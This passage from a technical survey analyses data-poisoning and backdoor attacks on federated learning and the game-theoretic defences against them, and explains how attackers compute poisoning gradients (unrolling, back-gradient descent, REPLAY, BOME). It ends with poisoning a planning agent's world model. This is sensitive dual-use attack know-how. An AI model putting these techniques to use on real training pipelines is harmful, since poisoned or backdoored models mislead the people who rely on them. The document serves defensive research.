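$$\mathcal L_D=c\,\mathcal L_A+r(\theta,\phi),$$

where $r$ is whatever part of the defender's reward the attacker's reward does not mirror. At the attacker's best response, $\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D$ is no longer zero but $\nabla_\phi r$, and the shortcut drops the term

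$$-\nabla_{\theta\phi}\mathcal L_A\,(\nabla_{\phi\phi}\mathcal L_A)^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi r .$$

If $\mathcal L_A$ is $\mu$-strongly concave in $\phi$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, the inverse Hessian can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $1/\mu$. The mixed derivative can lengthen it by at most $L_{21}$. Hence

$$\text{size of the dropped term}\ \le\ \frac{L_{21}}{\mu}\,\|\nabla_\phi r\| .$$

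The shortcut's error depends on how $r$ changes with the attack, not on how large $r$ is. The cost of running a strict defence, for example, depends only on $\theta$, so the shortcut differentiates it correctly. A small mismatch that depends on the attack can cause a harmful error if the attacker reacts strongly to changes in the defence.

In the two-number example, let $\phi$ be the strength of the attack, and suppose that stronger attacks are easier to trace, which is worth $0.5\phi$ to the defender:

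$$\mathcal L_A=\theta\phi-\tfrac12\phi^2,\qquad \mathcal L_D=-\mathcal L_A+0.5\phi .$$

The attacker's best response is still $\phi^*=\theta$, but the defender's reward is now $V=0.5\theta-\tfrac12\theta^2$.

| Defence $\theta$ | Defender's reward $V$ | Gradient with the attack held fixed | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 | 0 |
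| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

At $\theta=0.2$ the shortcut has the wrong sign. A defender who followed it would lower $\theta$ to 0 and lose its entire reward of 0.08, whereas raising $\theta$ to 0.5 would increase the reward to 0.125. Here $L_{21}$ and $\mu$ are both 1 and $\nabla_\phi r$ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the difference between the last two columns.

The shortcut is safest far from the solution. Whenever its gradient is longer than the bound, a small enough step along it raises the defender's true reward, as it does at $\theta=1$. But the gradient shrinks as the defender approaches the point where the shortcut would stop, and the dropped term may not shrink with it. Running more simulations cannot correct the resulting error, because it comes from the formula, not from sampling.

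A defender can check whether the implicit term may matter without computing second derivatives. After the attacker's steps have converged, the defender can estimate $\nabla_\phi\mathcal L_D$ from simulated runs, as with any other policy gradient. The estimate should be close to zero in a strictly competitive game. If it is clearly nonzero, the implicit term may matter. Pan and colleagues' algorithm does not include this check.

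*Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games between zero-sum and general-sum, and solves games in that class through a sequence of zero-sum subproblems instead of treating the whole game as zero-sum. The method needs fewer gradient evaluations than methods for general-sum games, but it requires the game to be monotone, a property related to convexity that games between neural-network policies usually lack.

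## Are attackers and defenders in federated learning strictly competitive?

Pan and colleagues' shortcut relies on strict competitiveness, the equation $r_D=c\,r_A+d$ with $c<0$. In both versions of their game, the defender's reward in each round is $-F(\hat w)$, where $\hat w$ is the cleaned model and $F$ is its average loss on all clients' clean data. The equation therefore fixes the attacker's reward too:

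$$r_A=\frac{F(\hat w)+d}{|c|}.$$

An attacker who fits the assumption cares only about the clean loss. Since $c$ and $d$ are the same for every attack type, all types must also have the same reward, even though their objectives differ. The shortcut would still work if $c$ and $d$ varied between types, because the defender computes a gradient for each type and then averages them, but every type of attacker would have to want a high clean loss.

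### Untargeted attacks

An attacker who maximises $F$ fits the assumption exactly, with $c=-1$ and $d=0$. Pan et al. and Li et al. both describe the untargeted attacker this way and conclude that the game is naturally zero-sum, but their formulas for the attacker's reward differ slightly from this description.

In Li and colleagues' formula, a purely untargeted attacker maximises the average loss on the malicious clients' own data, $F_{\text{mal}}$. If these clients make up a share $m$ of the total, and $F_{\text{hon}}$ is the average loss on the honest clients' data, then $F=mF_{\text{mal}}+(1-m)F_{\text{hon}}$ and

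$$r_D+r_A=(1-m)\,(F_{\text{mal}}-F_{\text{hon}}).$$

With IID data, the two losses are nearly equal and the game is close to zero-sum. With non-IID data, they can differ a lot. Suppose the honest clients' loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, the malicious clients' loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and 10% of clients are malicious.

| Shared model $w$ | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.65 | 2 |
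| 0 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0 |

Moving the model from 0 to 1 makes both players worse off, which cannot happen in a strictly competitive game. The attacker may want to raise everyone's loss and use its own data only because it cannot see the rest. This aim does not change the gradient, because the attacker's response depends on the function it actually optimises.

Li and colleagues' experiments avoid most of this problem. Their data are non-IID, with ten groups of clients that each hold mostly images of one class. But they spread the malicious clients evenly across the groups, so those clients' combined data resemble the data of all clients. An attacker who had compromised the devices of a single hospital or region would not have such a balanced sample.

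Pan and colleagues' formula also departs from strict competitiveness because it gives the attacker zero reward in any round in which the server picks none of the attacker's clients, while the defender's reward is still $-F$. Strict competitiveness would require the defender's reward to equal $d$ in all such rounds, however good or bad the model was. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 picked per round, about a third of rounds contain no malicious client. Damage that persists through those rounds lowers the defender's reward but does not raise the attacker's. Li and colleagues dropped the zero-reward exception.

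### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor attacker wants a low value of $B$, the loss on inputs that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. It usually also wants the model to work well on clean inputs, so Pan and colleagues have it minimise $\lambda F+(1-\lambda)B$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. To that extent the attacker and the defender want the same thing. Putting this objective into the equation for strict competitiveness gives

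$$(1+|c|\lambda)\,F=-|c|(1-\lambda)\,B-d .$$

A good backdoor lowers the loss on triggered inputs and leaves the clean loss roughly where it was, whereas strict competition would require the clean loss to rise in exact proportion. In Li and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a backdoor attack raised the share of triggered images classified as the attacker wanted from 10 to 100 per cent, while clean accuracy went from 70.8 to 71.4 per cent. The attacker succeeded fully without harming a defender who is scored on clean performance.

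Pan and colleagues nevertheless state that backdoor attacks satisfy strict competitiveness, and refer to their Appendix D for the reason. That appendix proves that an equilibrium exists and that the algorithm converges, but contains no argument about backdoor payoffs. In a separate appendix on limitations, they call the two players' objectives "general-sum" and write that assuming strict competitiveness in effect aligns them. They add that relaxing this assumption would let the framework cover more problems, though it would put the shortcut at risk.

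In the later paper, Li and colleagues claim strict competitiveness only for untargeted attacks. They still assume it for every attack type, and their convergence theorem relies on that assumption, so the theorem does not cover the backdoor attacks in their experiments.

The defender's reward is also a problem here. A defender who maximises $-F$ has no reason to remove a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy alone, especially since clipping or removing neurons can reduce accuracy. The trained defences do remove backdoors, so the reward in the experiments presumably includes the trigger somehow, and Li and colleagues mention that the server estimates its reward partly from simulated triggers. Suppose the defender maximises $-F+\kappa B$, where $\kappa>0$ is the weight it puts on resisting the backdoor. Then

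$$r_D=-\frac{\kappa}{1-\lambda}\,r_A-\Big(1+\frac{\kappa\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big)F .$$

The last term is the part of the defender's reward that the attacker's reward does not mirror. The shortcut is wrong to the extent that the clean loss changes with the attack at the attacker's best response, according to the error bound for nearly competitive games. A large network may be able to learn a backdoor with no effect on clean performance, in which case the shortcut gives the correct gradient even though the assumption of strict competition is false.

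If the backdoor does some harm to clean performance, the shortcut can fail badly. Let $\phi$ be the strength of the attack and $\theta$ the strictness of the defence, with

$$B=\tfrac12(\phi-1-\theta)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12a\phi^2+\tfrac12\theta^2 .$$

The attacker needs a stronger attack to plant the backdoor when the defence is stricter. The constant $a$ measures how much the attack harms clean performance, and the defence itself harms it by $\tfrac12\theta^2$. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the attacker's best response is $\phi^*=(1+\theta)/(1+a)$. The defender maximises $-F+B$.

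| Harm $a$ | Gradient at $\theta=0$, attack held fixed | True gradient at $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | −0.074 |

With $a=0.1$, a defender who follows the shortcut tightens the defence until $\theta=0.1$. This lowers the defender's reward from −0.037 to −0.050, because the attacker responds by attacking harder, which does more harm to clean performance.

Mixed attacks combine both objectives. Pan and colleagues' attacker then maximises

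$$(1-\rho)F-\rho\,[\lambda F+(1-\lambda)B],$$

where $\rho$ is the share of malicious clients that run the backdoor attack. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the weight on $F$ is $1-1.5\rho$. A coalition in which more than two thirds of the clients work on the backdoor therefore wants a low clean loss, and one with a smaller share wants a high clean loss.

The two groups can also interfere with each other. In Li and colleagues' tests with plain averaging, a backdoor attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded on 78 per cent of triggered images when run alone. When other clients ran an untargeted attack at the same time, clean accuracy fell to 11 per cent. The backdoor's success rate also fell, to 18 per cent, because a model that has nearly stopped working cannot reliably produce the attacker's label.

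### The learner in a poisoning attack

The standard poisoning problem is general-sum even if the attack is untargeted, because the attacker maximises the clean loss $L_c(w)$ while the learner minimises $L_c(w)+\varepsilon L_p(x,w)$, where $L_p$ is the loss on the poison. Training ends where

$$\nabla_w L_c=-\varepsilon\,\nabla_w L_p .$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the attacker's objective, and the implicit term in the hypergradient is the learner's response multiplied by this slope. The slope is zero only if the poison contributes no gradient at the trained model. With a strictly convex loss, that model would be the same as one trained on clean data alone. An attacker who has changed such a model at all therefore cannot rely on the payoffs to make the implicit term vanish.

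The defender in the meta-Stackelberg game is different because its reward depends only on clean data. To let the server estimate this reward, Li and colleagues give it a small sample of clean data (100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10) and use generative models to produce more. During real training, the server can also reconstruct clients' data from their updates, blurring the results to protect privacy. Reconstructing private data is hard to reconcile with the purpose of federated learning. Images reconstructed from a malicious client's update may also be poisoned, in which case the server would measure its reward on contaminated data.

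### A game over trust scores

*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) defines the payoffs of a backdoor game by how much weight the server gives each client's update. In each round, the server averages all the updates into a trial model and searches for a small pattern that makes this model assign almost any image to one class. It then adds the pattern to its own clean images and measures the share of them that each client's model assigns to that class. A client's "genuine score" $p_i$ is 1 minus that share, and the server weights the clients' updates by their scores.

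Let $S$ be the total score of the malicious clients minus the total score of the honest ones. The server minimises $S$. The attacker maximises

$$S+\beta\sum_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the amount of triggered data at malicious client $i$, as a fraction of its clean data, and $\beta$ is a weight. More triggered data make the backdoor stronger but lower the client's score.

Jia and colleagues call this a zero-sum Stackelberg game because, they reason, adding the extra term to the server's objective doesn't change the server's best choice, since only the attacker controls $r_i$. This is correct for a server that acts after receiving the updates, as theirs does in each round. But a server that commits first can influence $r_i$ through the attacker's response, so the extra term can change its best choice. The same was true in the earlier two-number example, where stronger attacks were easier to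 trace and treating the game as zero-sum gave the leader a gradient with the wrong sign.

The mismatch has little practical effect in FedGame because neither player differentiates through the other's response. The server searches for triggers with an existing method, and the attacker tries values of $r_i$ in steps of 0.1.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are proxies for the players' ultimate goals, which are a clean model for the server and a backdoored one for the attacker. The scores also leave out clean accuracy. In tests with 10 clients, 6 of them malicious, FedGame cut the success rate of a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 to 8.9 per cent with IID data and 11.8 per cent with non-IID data. Under FLTrust, the same attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But FedGame's clean accuracy with IID data was 74.8 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for plain averaging without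 an attack. Some loss is expected when the server gives little weight to six of the ten clients. An attacker who also wanted to lower accuracy would benefit from that 6-point drop, but the game's payoffs do not include it.

Optimising the amount of triggered data gained the attacker almost nothing. Jia and colleagues report that on MNIST this attack succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time, about the same as without any attack and practically the same as for an attacker who did not optimise. Optimising the trigger pattern raised success to 12.4 per cent. Jia and colleagues also prove that the defended model stays close to one trained without an attack, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

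### Costs and competitors

Other plausible payoffs also break strict competitiveness. Attacks can be expensive, and a stronger attack may carry a higher risk of detection. If the attacker maximises $F-k(\phi)$, where $k(\phi)$ accounts for the expense and detection risk of attack $\phi$, then $r_D=-r_A-k(\phi)$. Because $k(\phi)$ varies with the attack, the shortcut may be wrong. An expense the attacker has already paid, such as the price of a fixed number of compromised phones, only adds a constant and doesn't break strict competitiveness.

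A participant may also be a business rival that wants a good model for itself. Suppose a bank's reward is $\beta F_{\text{others}}-F_{\text{own}}$, where $\beta$ measures how much it gains from its rivals' errors. If all the banks use the same model and have similar data, the reward is approximately $(\beta-1)F$. The bank then has the same objective as the server when $\beta$ is below 1, but when $\beta$ is above 1 it is an untargeted attacker and the game is strictly competitive.

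This division no longer holds if the bank can repair the model it receives. Under plain averaging, a bank that adds a known error to its update can subtract its share of that error from the new shared model. It then has a good model while its rivals use a damaged one. The bank's reward depends on both models, but the server's reward depends only on the shared one, so no equation of the form $r_D=c\,r_A+d$ can relate the two rewards.

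### The meta-Stackelberg defence against fixed attacks

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of defence in simulation. They trained meta-RL against fixed attacks and meta-SG against attackers that used reinforcement learning to respond to the defence. The simulations had 10 clients, while the tests had 100, of which the server picked 10 per round. By default, 10 clients ran an untargeted attack and 5 ran a backdoor attack, although the appendix gives 20 for the untargeted attacks.

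The next table shows results for meta-RL on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then backdoor success, in per cent. IPM and LMP are untargeted model poisoning attacks. BFL and DBA are backdoor attacks in which malicious clients train on triggered images. DBA splits the trigger and uses 20 clients. NeuroClip cleans the model by limiting how strongly its neurons can respond.

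| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 68.3 / 10.5 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| BFL | 71.4 / 100 | 71.5 / 100 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
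| IPM and BFL | 31.0 / 82.2 | 69.1 / 100 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP and DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

Meta-RL's advantage is almost entirely against backdoors. It beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point against the two untargeted attacks, which come closest to being strictly competitive. Differences this small may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds and did not report how much results varied across runs. Against DBA, alone or in a mixture, meta-RL reduced backdoor success much further than FLTrust did, although more than a fifth of triggered images still produced the attacker's label.

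The BFL entry for FLTrust with NeuroClip looks like a copying error. Its figures match the no-attack figures to four decimal places, even though BFL completely bypassed FLTrust when NeuroClip was not used.

A fixed threshold does badly because the defender's two goals conflict. When Li and colleagues tightened a norm bound from 0.2 to 0.05 against DBA, backdoor success fell from 99.9 to 43.9 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 63.1 to 36.1 per cent. Meta-RL can change its settings in every round, which probably explains much of its advantage.

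A fixed attack does not respond to the defence, so the implicit term is zero whatever the payoffs are, and the table therefore does not test the Stackelberg shortcut.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

In Meta-SG, attackers respond to the defence. The most detailed figures are for backdoor attacks on MNIST after 250 rounds, and they show the percentage of images containing the trigger that the model gave the attacker's label. CRFL is a defence that limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise, and BRL is a backdoor attack that adapts using reinforcement learning.

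| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 82.6 | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| DBA | 43.9 | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| BRL | 99.0 | 89.9 | 21.0 |

BRL is an adaptive attack with a backdoor objective, so it violates strict competitiveness. Meta-SG still did far better against it than either alternative. Li and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the protection reduced it.

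Meta-SG did much worse when the server knew less about the attacker's objective. On CIFAR-10, it removed the adaptive backdoor when the server knew the trigger and the target label and had trained on the clients' real data. When the server knew the label but not the trigger, the backdoor succeeded nearly half the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded against the wrong label. Reconstructing clients' data and the trigger during training improved the results in both cases.

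Adaptive untargeted attacks are the fairest test of the shortcut, because the attacker responds to the defense and the two sides' payoffs are nearly opposed. Meta-SG adapted to these attacks quickly on both datasets, while meta-RL adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. But only meta-SG had trained against attacks of this kind. That could explain the difference in results, regardless of which gradient the defender used.

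On MNIST, meta-SG kept accuracy at 86.5 per cent against the adaptive attack it had trained on, compared with 90.2 per cent for plain averaging without an attack. Accuracy was slightly higher against two adaptive attacks it had not seen, at 86.9 and 87.2 per cent. Li and colleagues find this interesting, but the second unseen attack is the training attack with one adjustable number instead of three, so it should be weaker.

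They also prove a bound on how much the defence's reward can change under an unfamiliar attack. The bound depends on the total variation distance between training runs under the new attack and under the old ones, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two cases. If two attacks always send different updates, the distance is 1, its maximum. The bound is then at least as large as the full range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that every attack policy is fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who responds to the defence.

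The final accuracy is also a poor measure of how well pre-training solved the game. Against IPM on CIFAR-10, the pre-trained defence reached only 12.8 per cent accuracy without further adaptation, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, while adapting from a random starting policy gave 37.6 per cent. On MNIST, pre-training alone gave 61.3 per cent, adapting from a random policy gave 41.3, and pre-training followed by adaptation gave 89.5. Pre-training supplies a useful starting point, but many other starting points might have worked as well, including some that training with an inaccurate gradient would reach.

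Accuracy also depends heavily on the server's clean data. Reducing the sample from 100 MNIST images to 20, which left out two digits, lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. Accuracy was 75.7 per cent with a sample of 100 images so biased towards one digit that another was missing. With a biased sample, the defender estimates its reward on different data from the attacker's, which makes their payoffs less opposed, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from the general harm of poor data.

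The results against BRL are good evidence that training against simulated adaptive attackers can produce a useful defence even when attacker and defender are not strictly competitive. They don't show whether the gradient was accurate, because a defence can improve a lot by following a roughly correct gradient and still stop in the wrong place. The comparisons were with fixed defences, which a partly optimised defence could beat. Li and colleagues did not train a version with the implicit term, which would have shown how much the shortcut left out.

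## Can the gradient be computed without inverting the Hessian?

An attacker whose objective does not mirror the learner's cannot drop the implicit term from its gradient, but it can get that term without solving a linear system. It can differentiate through the training steps or compare the poison's gradient at two slightly different models.

### Following the training steps

Suppose the learner starts from a fixed $w_0$ and takes $K$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\beta$:

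$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\beta\,\nabla_w f(x,w_k).$$

Each step is an ordinary function of $x$ and $w_k$, so the chain rule gives the response $D_k=dw_k/dx$ one step at a time:

$$D_{k+1}=(I-\beta\,\nabla_{ww}f)\,D_k-\beta\,\nabla_{wx}f,\qquad D_0=0.$$

The first term carries forward the poison's effect on earlier steps, and the second adds its direct effect on the current step. This method, called unrolling, multiplies by the Hessian but does not invert it. The round-by-round formula for federated averaging is the same calculation with an average over clients in each round.

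In the one-number example with step size 0.5, the formula becomes $D_{k+1}=0.45D_k+0.05$, and so

$$D_K=0.0909\,(1-0.45^K).$$

One step gives 55 per cent of a fully trained model's response, and five steps give 98 per cent. The attacker's gradient at $x=2$ is −0.045 after one step, −0.0733 after five, and −0.0744 at the end of training.

If the Hessian is constant, as it is here, $K$ steps of unrolling give the same response as $K$ terms of the Neumann series. The two differ when the curvature changes during training. In the earlier nonconvex example at $x=-0.3$, implicit differentiation of a half-trained model at $w=0.5$ gave a response of −4, but the true value was 1.17. Unrolling from the same point with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.1 after one step and 0.2 after two. These values are too small but have the right sign, and the response approaches 1.17 as the model converges.

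### What a short unroll misses

Training takes thousands of steps, and an attacker who unrolls only a few of them gets a biased gradient. In a direction with constant curvature $h$, $K$ steps of size $\beta$ capture a share $1-(1-\beta h)^K$ of the full response. With $\beta=0.5$, five steps capture 97 per cent where the curvature is 1, but only 2.5 per cent where it is 0.01. A short unroll therefore mostly measures the effect of the poison along directions of high curvature.

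Unrolling too few steps can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose that, after full training, raising $x$ by 1 raises one parameter, with curvature 1, by 0.1 and another, with curvature 0.01, by 1. The attacker's loss has slope 1 in the first parameter and $-1$ in the second, so the true gradient is $0.1-1=-0.9$. Five unrolled steps give $0.097-0.025=+0.072$, and the sign stays wrong until the attacker unrolls 22 steps.

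The bias arises because the simulated learner differs from the real one. If the real learner stops after five steps, the five-step gradient is exact and the implicit gradient is wrong. The same is true of federated averaging with several local steps, where implicit differentiation of the pooled loss overstated the response.

Unrolling more steps reduces the bias but takes more memory. Storing $D_k$ itself is out of the question for a large model, because it has one entry for every pair of a parameter and a poison number. Attackers therefore usually work backwards. They start with the vector $a_K=\nabla_w\ell$ at the final model and compute

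$$a_k=(I-\beta\,\nabla_{ww}f)\,a_{k+1},$$

adding $-\beta\,\nabla_{xw}f\,a_{k+1}$ to the gradient at each step. This involves only vectors, but the derivatives at step $k$ depend on $w_k$, so the attacker needs every intermediate model in reverse order. A model with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, and 10,000 copies of it take 40 gigabytes.

### Back-gradient descent and MetaPoison

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González and Wongrassamee, 2017) introduced back-gradient descent. The attacker avoids storing the models by running the learning procedure in reverse to reconstruct them, accumulating the gradient along the way. This attack could target any learner trained by gradient descent, including neural networks, whereas earlier gradient-based attacks worked only on a few kinds of two-class model.

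Reversing training magnifies rounding errors. In the one-number example, each training step shrinks the distance to the optimum to 45 per cent of its previous value, so each reversed step multiplies any rounding error by about 2.2. Over 20 steps, the error grows by a factor of almost nine million. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) mentions numerical precision as one reason for not reversing training, and adds that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible.

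Back-gradient descent did well on small problems, with 1,000 training images from MNIST, but poorly on the full dataset. In Lu and colleagues' test on a convolutional network, it took 2,153 hours, compared with 75 for TGDA. The attack made its 1,260 poison images one after another, at about 1.7 hours each, so the 29-fold difference does not measure how much slower unrolling is than implicit differentiation. Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as the limit of the unrolled method as the number of steps goes to infinity.

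MetaPoison (Huang et al., 2020) uses a very short unroll and averages the gradient over several models. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues ran it with two unrolled steps and 24 models. Two steps capture 80 per cent of the response in the one-number example, but only 1 per cent in a direction with curvature 0.01 and the same step size. Averaging makes the poison less dependent on any one model's parameters, but it does not remove the bias from the short unroll, because every model's unroll is equally short. This bias may partly explain why MetaPoison did less damage than TGDA, although MetaPoison was also designed for a different kind of attack.

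### Differentiating a whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues removed the truncation bias by differentiating through the entire training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few intermediate models and recomputes the rest as needed. It divides training into $k$ segments and saves only the model at the start of each. It then retrains the last segment from its saved model, divides that segment in the same way, and repeats this until it holds $k$ consecutive models in memory. After backpropagating through these models, it deletes them and moves to the preceding segment.

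For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ models and runs training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 1,024 steps and $k=32$, it stores about 64 models instead of 1,024 and runs training three times instead of once. The backward calculation adds more computation, since differentiating through a gradient step takes two to three times as many operations as computing the gradient. Replaying gives the same models only if training is deterministic, so the user must fix the order of the data and every other random choice. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

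With standard training procedures, even exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the function itself, because small changes to the training data can change the trained model so erratically that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the function nearby. This is the same difficulty as the jumps between minima.

They therefore changed the training procedure. To measure how smoothly a procedure responds to changes in its data, they train the model three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. They then score, from −1 to 1, whether each parameter moved the same way in both halves of the shift, giving more weight to parameters that moved a lot. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the score improved when they made the network wider, moved its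 normalisation layers ahead of the nonlinear ones, and scaled down its final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Gradient ascent on the training images also raised the validation loss further for procedures with higher scores.

In the poisoning test, the attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5 per cent. Starting from the original images, the attacker repeatedly computed the gradient of the validation loss through a full training run and moved each pixel value a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. After each update, the researchers trained a new model from a random starting point on reshuffled data, so the measured damage does not depend on a warm start. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent, nearly tripling the error rate. The strongest earlier attack tested lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point when the poison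 had to be valid images.

A real attacker cannot choose a smooth training procedure for its victim. Engstrom and colleagues computed the gradients on a learner modified to train smoothly. When they gave the same poison to a standard version of the learner, accuracy still fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, so most of the damage carried over.

The drop is larger than the 5.54 points that TGDA achieved against a ResNet-18 with 3 per cent poison, but the two attacks are hard to compare. Engstrom and colleagues' attacker optimised labels as well as images, while TGDA left labels correct. Their poison also replaced clean images, while TGDA's was added to them, and the networks differed. The result still shows that a small share of poison can do serious damage to a neural network, which earlier experiments had left in doubt. However, the attack required knowledge of all the training data, which a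 malicious client in a federated system does not have.

### Replacing the optimality condition with an inequality

Value-function methods need no second derivatives at all. Instead of requiring $w$ to be the learner's best response, they require its training loss to be no higher than the lowest possible training loss, $V(x)$:

$$\max_{x,w}\ \ell(x,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(x,w)=f(x,w)-V(x)\le 0.$$

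The two problems are equivalent, even for a nonconvex training loss. The attacker now controls $w$ too, but the constraint forces it to be a model that training could have produced. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of $V$ is $\nabla_x f$ at the trained model $w^*$, so

$$\nabla_x q=\nabla_x f(x,w)-\nabla_x f(x,w^*),\qquad \nabla_w q=\nabla_w f(x,w).$$

Here, the theorem gives an accurate gradient for the problem the attacker wants to solve, because the attacker keeps its own objective $\ell$ and uses $V$ only in the constraint.

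A penalty method turns the constraint into a cost and maximises $\ell-\lambda q$ for some large $\lambda$. For a given $x$, the best $w$ is then a model $w_\lambda$ slightly displaced from $w^*$ in the direction that helps the attacker. If $\ell$ depends on $x$ only through the model, the gradient with respect to the poison is

$$-\lambda\,\big[\nabla_x f(x,w_\lambda)-\nabla_x f(x,w^*)\big].$$

The displacement $w_\lambda-w^*$ makes it unnecessary to invert the Hessian explicitly. To first order, the displacement equals $(\nabla_{ww}f)^{-1}\nabla_w\ell/\lambda$, so it is smaller in directions where the training loss curves more sharply. Substituting this expression into the bracket gives the implicit term of the hypergradient, and $\lambda$ cancels.

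The one-number example at $x=2$ shows how large $\lambda$ has to be.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Displaced model $w_\lambda$ | Gradient from the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.500 | −0.136 |
| 10 | 0.100 | −0.0818 |
| 100 | 0.174 | −0.0751 |
| Exact hypergradient | 0.182 | −0.0744 |

A larger penalty reduces the bias but makes the result more sensitive to unfinished training, since $\lambda$ multiplies the difference between two nearly equal gradients. After three rounds of training, the model is at 0.165 instead of 0.182. Using 0.165 for $w^*$ gives a gradient of −0.065 with $\lambda=10$, but +0.091 with $\lambda=100$, which has the wrong sign. Implicit differentiation gave −0.0759 at the same partly trained model.

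### How BOME chooses the penalty

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, set the penalty automatically at every step. Their algorithm takes $T$ ordinary training steps from the current $w$ and uses the resulting model $\hat w$ in place of $w^*$, defining $\hat q(x,w)=f(x,w)-f(x,\hat w)$. It treats $\hat w$ as a constant, so it doesn't differentiate through the training steps.

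It then looks for a direction $d$ in which to move $x$ and $w$ together. The direction should be as close as possible to $\nabla\ell$, the one the attacker would like, while reducing the violation of the constraint at a guaranteed rate:

$$\min_d\ \|\nabla\ell-d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla\hat q\cdot d\le-\eta\,\|\nabla\hat q\|^2.$$

If $\nabla\ell$ already satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise the solution subtracts just enough of $\nabla\hat q$ to satisfy it. Both cases fit one formula:

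$$d=\nabla\ell-\lambda\nabla\hat q,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(\eta+\frac{\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\hat q}{\|\nabla\hat q\|^2},\ 0\Big).$$

Ye and colleagues use $\eta=0.5$ and $T=10$ by default, and found that a single training step was often enough.

Starting at $x=2$ with a fully trained model, the first BOME step changes only $w$, because $\hat q$ has a gradient of zero there. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ moves from 0.182 to 0.1. If the inner steps then return to 0.182, the second step uses $\lambda=10.4$ and moves $x$ in the direction −0.085, close to the hypergradient of −0.0744.

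The convergence theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimiser and satisfies the PL condition, that the gradients of both objectives change at a bounded rate, and that both objectives and their gradients are bounded. These assumptions conflict if $w$ can take any value, because the PL condition makes the loss grow at least quadratically with distance from the minimiser, so it has no upper bound. They can all hold only within a bounded region, and the algorithm would have to stay inside it.

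Given the assumptions, the theorem bounds a combined measure of how far the algorithm is from a stationary point and how badly it violates the constraint. After $K$ updates with a suitable step size, this measure is of order $K^{-1/4}+e^{-bT}$ for some positive $b$. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many updates. The second term is the bias from stopping the inner training early, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of inner steps $T$.

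A second theorem allows several local minima if the PL condition holds within each set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches the same minimum. BOME then approaches a stationary point of a problem in which the learner stays near its current minimum. This limits the guarantee's value to a poisoning attacker, because a victim who trains from a different starting point may reach another minimum.

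Ye and colleagues tested BOME on a task that is close to the reverse of poisoning. They gave half of the MNIST training images random labels and optimised the weight of each training example so that a model trained on the weighted data would do well on clean validation data. BOME matched or beat the methods based on second derivatives and took less computation. It has been less impressive in actual poisoning, as the 2026 comparison with KFAC showed.

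### Poisoning a world model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses BOME outside federated learning. The target is an agent that plans by trying out actions in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to them. The attacker alters some of the recorded experience that the developer uses to fine-tune the model, so that the agent plans badly.

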